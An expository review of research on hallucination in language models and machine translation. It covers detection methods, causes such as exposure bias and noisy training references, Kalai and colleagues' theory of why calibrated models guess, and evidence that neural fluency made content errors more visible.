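If intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations arise differently, a method that detects one might miss the other. Hajji and colleagues tested this with six small open models. They used *HalluLens* questions for extrinsic hallucination, and for intrinsic hallucination they used passages that lacked the answer, contradicted themselves or contradicted well-known facts.

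One of the methods they compared, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary. The researchers had each model answer the same question ten times with random sampling. The method groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p(m) log p(m)

where p(m) is the share of probability belonging to each meaning m. If all ten answers name General Ridgway as MacArthur's replacement, the entropy is zero. If they name ten different generals with equal probability, it is log 10, or about 2.3, which suggests that the model is guessing.

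A second group of methods uses attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. These methods extend an existing one called RAUQ, which computes a running confidence score for each token:

cₜ = α pₜ + (1 − α) aₜ cₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the probability of the token, aₜ is its attention to the previous token, and α sets the balance between the token's own probability and the confidence carried forward. Hajji and colleagues tried replacing aₜ with the average attention to the input, reasoning that a model relying on memory attends less to the input.

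Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic hallucinations but did poorly on intrinsic ones, where methods using attention did better. Hajji and colleagues suggest that a model without the relevant knowledge gives a different answer each time, whereas a model given a contradictory passage gives much the same answer every time. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a hallucinated answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. With Qwen 2.5 7B and self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy scored 0.47, the original RAUQ, which also uses attention, scored 0.71, and the version using attention to the input scored 0.72. Using attention in either form therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

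The experiment has weaknesses that probably favour the attention methods. Hajji and colleagues chose the α that gave the best AUROC on the same benchmarks they used for the comparison. They also pooled questions from different data sets before calculating the scores. A detector could therefore do well on the pooled extrinsic questions partly by assigning higher uncertainty to invented species than to ordinary Wikipedia topics, even if it was not very good at finding wrong answers about the Wikipedia topics.

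In a broader comparison, Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 ways of estimating uncertainty on three *HalluLens* tasks and on RAGTruth, keeping the data sets separate. RAGTruth is a collection of answers and summaries in which people have marked content that the source doesn't support. Because these labels exist only for the outputs of certain older models, the study used Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. Each task had about 2,000 test questions.

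Most methods were moderately or strongly informative on short Wikipedia questions, but on RAGTruth they often performed close to chance. This fits the earlier finding that uncertainty signals detect extrinsic hallucinations better than intrinsic ones. Attention was again among the more promising signals when there was a source. But for Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, counting the tokens in the answer worked better than the attention method, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.69. Hallucinations appeared in 85 per cent of that model's longest answers, compared with 27 per cent of its shortest.

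The results don't divide neatly into two types, however. Methods that look for contradictions between repeated answers worked fairly well on short questions and long answers about Wikipedia topics. They did less well on RAGTruth and on invented names, which are supposed to test extrinsic hallucination. Agnimo and colleagues compared the rankings of the methods using Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The average tau was only 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks with the same model, but between models on the same task it ranged from 0.30 for invented names to 0.71 for long answers.

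RAGTruth's labels also distinguish claims that conflict with the source from claims that have no basis in it, similar to the 2022 distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. The uncertainty methods ranked in much the same order for both types. The choice of detector depended far more on the task than on whether an unsupported claim also contradicted its source.

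## Why a model can write fluently without being faithful

Likelihood training rewards a network for making each token of the reference text more probable, whether that token is "the" or the name of a murder suspect. Tokens like "the" are far more common, and the patterns that govern them recur in almost every sentence, so a network learns to write grammatically long before it learns which name belongs in which sentence. Other weaknesses in the data and in the way systems generate text also make fluent sentences more likely to depart from their source.

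### What the objective pays for

Training gains can be counted in bits, where doubling a token's probability gains one bit. Take an invented reference sentence of 20 tokens, of which 19 are ordinary words and one is a name. If the network improves its grammar enough to double the probability of each ordinary token, it gains 19 bits. If it raises the probability of the correct name from 0.1 to 0.9, it gains

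log₂(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 3.2 bits

After the second change, the summary usually names the right person instead of the wrong one, but the change improves the objective only about a sixth as much as the first does.

This arithmetic explains the order in which a network learns better than it explains what the network has learned by the end of training. A network can make both gains, and once it has learned the grammar, names and numbers make up much of what is left to gain. They are also harder to learn, because learning about word order helps with all other sentences, while learning about one surname helps only where that surname appears. The objective also ignores how bad a wrong token is. If the reference says that police "closed in on" a man, giving some probability to "surrounded" raises the loss as much as giving the same probability to "stabbed".

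Koehn and Knowles published a series of translations that shows roughly this order. They trained English-to-Spanish systems on 0.4 million to 385.7 million words and had each system translate "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama". Some of the neural outputs, translated back into English, read as follows.

| Share of the training data | Neural output |
|---|---|
| 1/1024 | A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination |
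| 1/512 | List of a strategy to fight against the election of leaves of Ohio |
| 1/128 | A Republican strategy for the elimination of the re-election of Obama |
| 1/64 | Syrian strategy to counter the re-election of Obama |
| 1/32 or more | A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama |

With the least training data, the neural system could already produce a Spanish noun phrase, but nothing in it came from the source. Its BLEU score on the whole test set was 1.6, against 16.4 for a phrase-based system trained on the same data. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one with a sixteenth of the data (24.1 million words), and with all of it scored 31.1 against 28.4. The translation example is only one sentence, so it is weak evidence, and "leaves of Ohio" is not natural phrasing. Still, the words that depend most on the source, "Republican" and "Obama", were among the last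 to get a stable translation.

### When the language model outvotes the source

Bayes' rule gives another view of the problem. For a source x and a candidate output y,

p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y) / p(x)

Since p(x) is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends on the other two terms. The first, p(y), is how probable the sentence is regardless of the source. The second, p(x | y), is how well the sentence accounts for this source. The numbers below are invented.

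| Candidate | p(y) | p(x \| y) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common sentence unrelated to the source | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| The correct translation, an unusual sentence | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁷ |

The correct translation explains the source a thousand times better, but the unrelated sentence is ten thousand times more common, so its combined score is ten times higher.

A perfect model would not make this mistake. A German sentence about looking around is practically never the original of an English one about kidneys, so the true value of p(x | y) would be far below 10⁻⁴. Bayes' rule therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable, but it shows what happens when a network has learned only weakly which sentences correspond. In the extreme case, every candidate accounts for the source equally well, so p(y | x) reduces to p(y) and the system writes whatever is common in its training texts.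 This looks very much like what happened to "Look around you" in Koehn and Knowles' experiment. The system trained on software manuals and similar texts wrote "Switches to paused", and the one trained on medical texts produced the reference number and title of a work programme for 2002.

A phrase-based system has a separate component for p(x | y) and a record of which source words it has translated, but a neural translator has neither. Müller and colleagues suggest that the network may be able to ignore its representation of the source if that representation is unlike anything in training.

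They tried to restore the missing term. Their system proposed 50 translations of each sentence, ran the translation in reverse to estimate p(x | y), and reranked the candidates by

score = p(y | x)ᵃ × p(x | y)ᵇ × p(y)ᶜ

where a, b and c are weights chosen on familiar text. For their best system, the average BLEU score on unfamiliar subjects rose only from 12.5 to 13.0. Müller and colleagues suspect that the weights didn't suit the new subjects and that the 50 candidates were too much alike. If all 50 are about kidneys, reranking can only pick the best sentence about kidneys.

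A related method, reconstruction, rewards the network during training for translations from which it can recover the source. It reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects from 35 per cent of translations to 29 per cent. The drop supports the idea that ordinary training does too little to make the network preserve the source. But most of the hallucinations remained, so either reconstruction is a weak remedy or this shortcoming in training is only part of the cause.

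Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the balance between source and language directly. Alongside the translator they trained a language model that never sees the source, and they compared the probabilities that the two gave to each token of the reference:

margin = p(token | earlier tokens, source) − p(token | earlier tokens)

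A margin near zero means that the source made little difference to the prediction. That is harmless for a word like "the", which can often be predicted from grammar alone, but worrying for a name. A negative margin means that the network predicted the token worse with the source than without it, which is usually a sign of a bad training pair. In one pair from the training data, the Chinese sentence is about twins who differ in character, but the English sentence is a question about how somebody's mother kept the peace between two very different men. Over half of the English tokens had negative margins.

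Miao and colleagues changed the training objective to reward larger margins and to skip sentence pairs with too many negative margins. BLEU rose by 1.36 points for English to German, 1.50 for Chinese to English and 0.63 for English to French, and human judges saw improvements in both adequacy and fluency. BLEU averages over thousands of mostly ordinary sentences, so gains of this size are weak evidence about hallucinations, but they suggest that the translation models had relied too heavily on the words they had already generated.

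### Unfamiliar input

The clearest way to make a network rely less on its source is to give it a kind of text it has never seen. Koehn and Knowles trained German-to-English systems on five subjects and tested each on all five. These are the BLEU scores of the two systems trained on medical texts.

| Tested on | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| Medical texts | 39.4 | 43.5 |
| Law | 3.9 | 10.2 |
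| Software | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Film subtitles | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| The Koran | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The neural and phrase-based systems both do badly outside medicine, but the neural system's scores fall further. This pattern held for most combinations of subjects. In one of the few exceptions, a neural system trained on software texts scored 6.5 on medical texts, while its phrase-based counterpart scored 5.3.

When Müller and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer network and different test sentences, the gap in BLEU scores had closed. The medical systems averaged 11.7 and 11.8 on the other four subjects. But the neural system still hallucinated far more often, a difference the scores did not reflect.

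Unknown words explain only part of the failure. About 20 per cent of the words in the software test and about 19 per cent of those in the Koran test were new to the medical system, yet the neural system scored 17.1 on the software test and 1.1 on the Koran test. The texts were not unusually hard either, since a neural system trained on all five subjects averaged 35.4 on the same four tests.

In one of their examples, a translation goes wrong partway through. The German sentence says that production in Turkey amounts to 1.3 per cent of Chinese production. The medical system translated this as "the production in slkei is 1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drug makers grow many of their products in these cells, so "hamster" is a likely word after "Chinese" in medical writing. The system took the production, the percentage and the word "Chinese" from the source, but then generated a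 continuation that fit "Chinese" rather than the source.

A translation system can hallucinate even when the input is familiar. In 2018, Lee and colleagues found that adding a single word to the start of a source sentence could turn a sound translation into an unrelated one, and that many common neural designs were susceptible. The networks also had distinctive attention patterns when they hallucinated, and adding altered sentences to the training data made hallucinations significantly rarer.

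Raunak and colleagues found in 2021 that memorised training sentences were the most likely to produce hallucinations when someone altered the source. They measured memorisation by how much better networks translated a sentence when it was in their training data than when it had been left out. Presumably the network had tied the translation to the exact wording of the source and had learned little about its meaning.

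### One wrong word and the next

"Chinese hamster" also illustrates exposure bias, which arises because a network is trained to continue the reference text but must continue its own output when generating. Training includes no examples of what should follow "hamster" when the source is about trade. The continuation the network has learned is "ovary", and each further word makes the sentence more consistent with itself and harder to bring back to the source.

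Researchers disagreed about how much exposure bias matters in practice until Wang and Sennrich connected it to hallucination in 2020. They used minimum risk training, which trains a network on its own translations and makes those that score well against the reference more probable. This reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects, and they concluded that exposure bias was partly responsible. The method could help even when it didn't raise scores on familiar text, which may be why earlier studies had found little benefit.

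The experiment can't completely isolate the effect of exposure bias. Minimum risk training exposes the network to its own outputs during training, but it also replaces the token-by-token objective with a score for the whole sentence, and either change might account for some of the improvement.

### Training pairs that reward invention

A network can also learn to add unsupported content from reference texts that contain it. In XSum, for example, about three-quarters of the journalists' summaries used as references contain something that the article doesn't.

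Likelihood training reaches its optimum when the model's probabilities match those of the data. Suppose three in ten reference summaries give a first name that the article leaves out. The best-fitting model will then supply a first name three times in ten, even when it has to guess. Training also heavily penalizes a model that rules such names out. A reference token with a probability of 0.5 adds one bit to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.001 adds about ten. An unsupported name can therefore add as much loss as ten ordinary words, and the model reduces that loss by spreading some probability over names in general.

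In 2020, Kang and Hashimoto proposed a remedy called loss truncation, which ignores the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict, on the theory that many of them contain errors or unsupported facts. On a summarization task, human raters judged the resulting summaries more factually accurate than those from the comparison systems. However, the method may also discard correct but unusual references, since these are hard to predict too. Miao and colleagues' filter partly avoids this problem because an unusual sentence is also hard for the language model to predict, so the margin will still be positive if the source makes the sentence any easier to predict.

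Raunak and colleagues added mismatched pairs to a translation data set and found that particular patterns of mismatch led to the two main kinds of hallucination: translations detached from the source and translations stuck in a loop. They also found that hallucinations multiplied when one system was trained on another's output, which developers often do to get more or simpler examples.

Image captioning is a useful comparison because the source is a picture rather than text. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues compared the objects mentioned in captions with those in the pictures. A system might invent an object because it misread the picture or because it had learned which words usually occur together, as when it recognises a kitchen and adds a refrigerator. To tell these causes apart, they checked whether the errors resembled the predictions of an image classifier or those of a language model.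 The systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors like the language model's. This is a correlation across a small set of systems, but it fits the translation results well. They also found that the systems with the best scores on the usual measures did not always hallucinate least.

### Facts that appear only once

A chatbot answering from memory has no source text to neglect, so its errors need a different explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Both had learned the common pattern that an abbreviation stands for words with matching initials, but not the specific fact that PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

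*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) provides the theory behind that example. The theory applies first to base models, which have been pretrained on a large body of text but haven't gone through the later stages that turn them into assistants. Its central claim is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so whatever makes valid statements hard to recognise will also cause errors in producing them.

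Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contains no errors at all. Now set a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can sit this test if it labels a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem relates its mistakes on the test to the errors it generates:

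generation error ≥ 2 × (test error) − |V| / |E| − δ

The proof is short. The model can go wrong on the test in two ways:

- It may accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model accepts it only if it generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. So the model produces such statements at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
- It may reject a true statement because its probability is too low. Twice the share of these in the test equals the share of real text that falls below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, about the same share of its own output also falls below the threshold. True statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of that space, since each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|, and errors must fill the rest.

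The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling them all by one factor would improve the training objective, so training should already have corrected the error.

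Suppose a model has to state the birthday of somebody it has never read about. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, which is correct for the false ones and wrong for the true ones. Its test error is one half. By the theorem, it must then generate errors at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.73 per cent. A blind guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.73 per cent.

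Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts with no pattern to them, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data occur once, the base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, gives an earlier, simpler version of the result that doesn't include questions or "I don't know" answers.

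The bound holds even for a model that memorised every fact it saw once, because the proof uses those facts to estimate the facts the model never saw, which it has to guess. The idea behind this estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Somebody who has read a thousand obituaries, and found that 200 of them were about people mentioned nowhere else, can expect about a fifth of the next batch to be about people they haven't read about before.

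The full bound subtracts some corrections. For N training facts they come to

2 / (number of wrong answers) + (35 + 6 ln N) / √N + δ

With a million birthdays and perfect calibration, this lowers the guaranteed error rate from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. With a billion, the rate is about 19 per cent, so the simple version is safe only for very large collections of facts.

The same argument explains why good models make few grammatical errors. Rules of spelling and agreement recur so often that a good enough model can separate valid sentences from invalid ones with almost no test error. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is too weak to do this. It can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because the pronoun that decides it is too far back. Kalai and colleagues show that it must get at least half of such cases wrong. Reading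 more of the sentence removes this kind of error, but not errors about birthdays that are missing from the training data.

According to the 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues, cleaning the training data and adding examples of people admitting ignorance would not be enough to fix the problem. The likely reason is that a calibrated model answers a type of question about as often as its training texts do. For example, obituary writers give dates because families supply them, and the model learns to give dates just as often without having been given that information.

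### Why later training leaves the guesses in

Developers train base models further, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods, which reduces hallucination considerably. Kalai and colleagues argue that some hallucination survives because of how models are tested. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

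They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model whose chance of being right is c, answering is then worth

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is 70 per cent sure should abstain.

A penalty for wrong answers can change how models rank. On the short Wikipedia questions in *HalluLens*, GPT-4o answered 53 per cent correctly and 43 per cent wrongly, while Llama 3.1 405B answered 32 per cent correctly and 12 per cent wrongly. GPT-4o scores much higher on accuracy alone, but subtracting one point for each error puts Llama ahead by 20 to 10. The comparison is a little unfair because the prompts didn't mention a penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the rule included in the question.

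Their 2026 article tests the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The researchers added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer watching the leaderboard would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

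Kalai and colleagues show that whether a safeguard looks worthwhile depends on the scoring, but they don't train a model under the new scoring rule. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from training. It rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, and moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

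### Objections to the statistical account

Under the first part of the theory, a *calibrated* base model must make errors. This is narrower than the title suggests, because chatbots are no longer base models. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's internal probabilities for the answer options matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit and reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else, but it would be a poor model of language, which is the point of the theorem.

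Assuming that facts have no pattern simplifies the proof, but the assumption is only roughly true. Birthdays come close to having no pattern, but an author's later papers give strong hints about the title of their dissertation, and a model that picks up such hints can do better than the bound for patternless facts. The theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest that error rates may be even higher without it. Error rates could equally be lower if people mostly ask about things that many web pages discuss.

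Defining hallucination is also a problem. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's original framework defines truth only as membership in a body of documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the evaluator decide which statements are valid. Its bound also applies if a hallucination is defined as anything the training data doesn't support, but only because it assumes that the data is free of errors.

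The argument about scoring is harder to assess because it concerns what developers do. Simple arithmetic shows that guessing maximises accuracy, but the claim that pursuing accuracy keeps hallucinations in finished products is empirical, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Human preferences could produce the same result without any leaderboard, and changing the benchmarks would not remove their influence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), summarising earlier work, notes that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings inherit the preference.

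The theorem about one-off facts explains little about errors in summaries or translations, where the fact is in the prompt and the model only has to use it. Kalai and colleagues extend their framework to errors that contradict the prompt, such as miscounting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. The paper attributes the difference to V3 being badly suited to the task, partly because it reads tokens such as "SEE" instead of single letters. This explanation is reasonable for spelling, but it is too general to account for a translation model that is given text about Turkish industry and writes about hamsters.

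## The argument that better fluency made hallucination more visible

Phrase-based systems mistranslated plenty of sentences, but hallucination became a research topic of its own only after neural systems had begun to replace them. One explanation is that better fluency made it visible. "Visible" here means that researchers could pick out hallucination as a distinct kind of error, which does not imply that somebody reading a single fluent text would notice one. The argument has four premises:

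1. Fluency improved faster than accuracy.
2. Errors of content therefore became a larger share of the errors that remained.
3. In older systems, errors of content tended to come in broken sentences, and evaluators put them down to bad language.
4. The standard measures missed these errors, so researchers had to build new tests.

Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of neural and phrase-based translation between 2016 and 2019, when both were in use. In these comparisons, "accuracy" means agreement with the source, so omissions, additions and distortions all count as errors. The argument fits translation fairly well but fits summarization much less well, because the older summarizers were already fluent.

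### Whether fluency improved faster

Neural translation was clearly more fluent than phrase-based translation. *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (2017), a typical early comparison, covers nine language directions and reports that neural output was more fluent, with better word order and more accurate word endings, though it was poor on very long sentences. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018), by Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, reports that graders at WMT in 2016 preferred neural systems for fluency in every language pair they assessed. The graders also preferred neural systems for adequacy in every pair except Russian to English.

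A study can test the premise, however, only if it measures both fluency and adequacy. For *Integrating Machine Translation into MOOCs*, Castilho, Gaspari and colleagues (2017) had professional translators assess neural and phrase-based translations of 1,000 English sentences from online courses into German, Greek, Portuguese and Russian. The neural translations were more fluent. Moorkens and Georgakopoulou (2017) report in slides on the same four languages that the share of fluency ratings that were "native" or "near native" rose from 54.2 to 67.6 per cent for German and from 60.2 to 75.1 per cent for Russian, with smaller gains for Greek and Portuguese. Adequacy did not improve markedly, and the results for omissions, additions and mistranslations were mixed.

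The translators also corrected each translation until it was fit to publish. Castilho et al. report the details in a longer paper, *Evaluating MT for Massive Open Online Courses* (2018). For German, the neural system's BLEU score was 61.2, against 41.5 for the phrase-based one, and the translators pressed about a third fewer keys. Yet they took 72.8 seconds per segment instead of 74.8, a reduction of less than 3 per cent. They may have spent much of that time checking the meaning, which takes as long for a smooth sentence as for a rough one. However, this is only weak evidence, because the differences in editing effort were not statistically significant.

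Hotel descriptions are a counterexample. In *Machine Translation at Booking.com*, Levin, Dhanuka and Khalilov (2017) asked three native speakers per language to rate 150 lines on four-point scales, without telling them which system had produced each translation.

| | Phrase-based | Neural | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, adequacy | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.96 |
| German, fluency | 3.15 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
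| French, adequacy | 3.40 | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| French, fluency | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.75 |

Fluency rose by more than twice as much as adequacy in German, but the reverse was true in French, where adequacy almost reached the human level and fluency stayed well below it. The sample is small, and Levin and colleagues warn that the ratings are subjective. One of the online systems they also tested scored higher than the human translators on French adequacy.

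A more serious problem is that a one-point gain in fluency is not equivalent to a one-point gain in adequacy. German fluency also started lower than German adequacy, so it had more room to rise. The adequacy scale in the online-course study, like many earlier ones, did not penalize invented details. Fluency improved faster than adequacy on most of these scales, but a flat adequacy score is little evidence of whether systems were inventing more or less.

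### A larger share of fewer errors

Counting errors avoids some of the problems with scales. Klubička and colleagues had two annotators check three systems' Croatian translations of the same 100 English news sentences. The systems were an ordinary phrase-based one, a "factored" version with added grammatical information, and a neural one. The annotators did not know which system had produced which translation. They marked the words affected by each error and chose its type from a list with two main branches, accuracy and fluency.

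| Words marked | Phrase-based | Factored | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 289 | 230 | 197 |
| Omission | 35 | 23 | 49 |
| Addition | 22 | 19 | 13 |
| Left untranslated | 23 | 19 | 6 |
| All accuracy errors | 369 | 291 | 266 |
| All fluency errors | 641 | 518 | 188 or 203 |
| Total | 1,010 | 809 | 469 |
| Accuracy errors as a share of the total | 37% | 36% | 57–59% |

Fluency errors fell by about 70 per cent from the phrase-based system to the neural one, while accuracy errors fell by 28 per cent. As a share of all errors, accuracy errors rose from just over a third to well over half. The published table gives 188 fluency errors for the neural system, but its other figures imply 203. The fall in fluency errors is about 70 per cent with either count.

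These are counts of words, not of separate mistakes. A mistranslated five-word phrase counts five times, or ten if both annotators marked it. An omission counts as one word however much is missing, so the table probably understates omissions.

The factored system reduced accuracy errors and fluency errors by about a fifth each, so the ratio between them stayed the same. General improvement therefore did not by itself make content errors more prominent. The ratio changed only with the neural system, which improved the language much more than the content.

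The number of content errors still fell. Mistranslations and additions, the types closest to hallucination, together fell from 311 marked words to 210, even as their share of all errors rose from 31 per cent to about 45. Additions alone fell from 22 to 13, though such small numbers prove little. Somebody who switched to the neural system would therefore have seen fewer false statements, but those statements would have made up a larger share of the remaining errors. This is enough to support the second premise, since a researcher deciding what to fix next looks at the errors that remain.

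Omissions were the exception, rising from 35 to 49. Here and in a shorter version of the study, *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017), the researchers suggest that the neural system tends to sacrifice completeness for fluency. According to Klubička and colleagues, *Is Neural Machine Translation the New State of the Art?* by Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues also found more omissions in neural translations of Chinese patents. Most definitions of hallucination exclude omissions, so part of the growth in accuracy's share does not reflect more hallucination.

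The annotators also agreed less about the neural system's errors. Their agreement on whether a sentence contained any error (Cohen's kappa) was 0.80 for the phrase-based system and 0.51 for the neural one. Klubička and colleagues suspect that errors are less clear-cut in fluent text. Kappa also depends on how common errors are, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, content errors could become more prominent as a category even as individual ones became harder to identify.

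### Errors in broken sentences

At least on unfamiliar subjects, phrase-based systems made their content errors mostly in sentences that were not fluent. When Müller and colleagues tested systems trained on medical texts on other kinds of text, 57 per cent of the phrase-based translations and 84 per cent of the neural ones were inadequate. The hallucination rates, which count only translations that are at least partly fluent, were 4 per cent and 35 per cent. If all these figures describe the same sentences, about one in fourteen of the phrase-based system's inadequate translations was fluent enough to count as a hallucination, compared with about two in five of the neural system's. In the Koran passages, the annotator found 2 per cent of the phrase-based translations fluent, compared with 36 per cent of the neural ones.

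The difference between 4 and 35 per cent therefore has two causes. The neural system got more sentences wrong, and more of its wrong sentences were fluent. Each system's rate is the share of its translations that are inadequate multiplied by the share of those that are fluent, which is 0.57 × 0.07 for the phrase-based system and 0.84 × 0.42 for the neural one. Fluency explains most of the difference, whichever factor is changed first. A system with the neural system's fluency that got only as many sentences wrong as the phrase-based one would have a rate of 0.57 × 0.42, or about 24 per cent. Fluency would then account for 20 of the 31 points, and extra inadequate translations for the other 11. Changing the share of inadequate translations first gives 0.84 × 0.07, or about 6 per cent, which attributes 2 points to inadequacy and 29 to fluency.

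The split is rough. Müller and colleagues present the figures of 57 and 84 per cent as results for unfamiliar subjects in general, but the next sentence refers to "these two test sets", when there were four. If the figures cover only two subjects, the calculation is invalid. The calculation also assumes that partly adequate translations count the same way in all the percentages. The lead author alone graded all the sentences. The gap between 4 and 35 per cent is too wide to be chance, but a different grader might have drawn the line between "partly fluent" and "not fluent" elsewhere.

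The conditions were also extreme. On medical texts, the subject the systems had been trained on, the grader counted 2 per cent of the neural translations as hallucinations and 1 per cent of the phrase-based ones, no more than among the human translations.

Martindale and colleagues found much lower rates in less demanding conditions. They built 36 systems to translate TED talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. For each language they trained three phrase-based and three neural systems, using general texts, TED talks, or both. Their automatic test labelled fewer than 2 per cent of any system's translations (fewer than 40 of the 1,982 segments) as fluent but inadequate. The neural systems consistently had higher rates than the phrase-based ones, and the difference was large among systems with similarly low BLEU scores.

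One Farsi segment, whose English reference is "get smarter incentives", illustrates why. A neural system trained on TED talks produced "there's a lot of gamers", while a phrase-based system trained on the same talks produced a few English words around two Farsi words it left untranslated. Both outputs are useless, but only the neural one could pass for a translation.

The rates of 35 per cent and under 2 per cent are compatible. General training text that includes millions of film subtitles is much closer to a TED talk than medical training text is to the Koran. The automatic test also catches only translations that have almost nothing in common with the reference. Both experiments support the claim that phrase-based systems rarely produced fluent nonsense, but they differ greatly on how often neural systems did.

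The evidence on whether evaluators mistook content errors for bad language is thinner. Castilho et al. review several older studies that bear on the question. In 2004, Elliott and colleagues set out to annotate only fluency errors in English translations from French and found that "adequacy errors were also detectable as contributors to disfluency". In 2015, Costa-jussà and Farrús found that fluency judgements were more closely related to errors of meaning than to errors of syntax, spelling or word form. In 2010, Ljubešić and colleagues classified the sentences from a Croatian system that had not received top marks. In 39.7 per cent of them, the individual words were right, but faulty word order or punctuation had changed the meaning. An evaluator could reasonably treat such a sentence as having either a language error or a content error.

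The Croatian experiment with three systems used annotation rules that worked against such misclassification. Accuracy took priority over fluency wherever the source contained the information needed. For example, one system translated "websites provide" with a singular noun and a plural verb. This looks like a grammatical error, but the English noun is plural, so the annotators had to record a mistranslation and ignore the agreement error it caused.

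Content errors could still be counted as fluency errors in only one category, "unintelligible". Annotators applied it to 46 words from the phrase-based system and none from the neural one. Counting all 46 as accuracy errors would raise the accuracy share of the phrase-based system's errors from 37 to 41 per cent. Misclassification could therefore explain only a small part of the change in this study, although it could have mattered more where evaluators had looser instructions.

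This premise is also in some tension with the claim that fluency improved faster. If evaluators used to record content errors as bad language, older systems were less accurate than their scores suggested, and some of the apparent gain in fluency was a gain in accuracy. Martindale and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that graders gave clumsy translations lower adequacy scores than they deserved, which would make the neural systems' gains in accuracy look too large. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in these comparisons.

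### What the usual scores missed

In his blog post about the Cotto descriptions, Reiter argued that BLEU and similar measures do not account for hallucination. For the reference "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers," for example, he thought the false "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers" would probably score higher than the true "Cotto is a coffee shop. It is located near The Bakers."

It is easy to check by hand. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the output's runs of one to four words that also occur in the reference, the formula is

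BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Counting each full stop as a word gives these results.

| | The false text (pub) | The true text (coffee shop) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7/8 | 9/13 |
| Runs of two | 5/7 | 7/12 |
| Runs of three | 3/6 | 5/11 |
| Runs of four | 1/5 | 3/10 |
| Length penalty | 0.88 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.48 |

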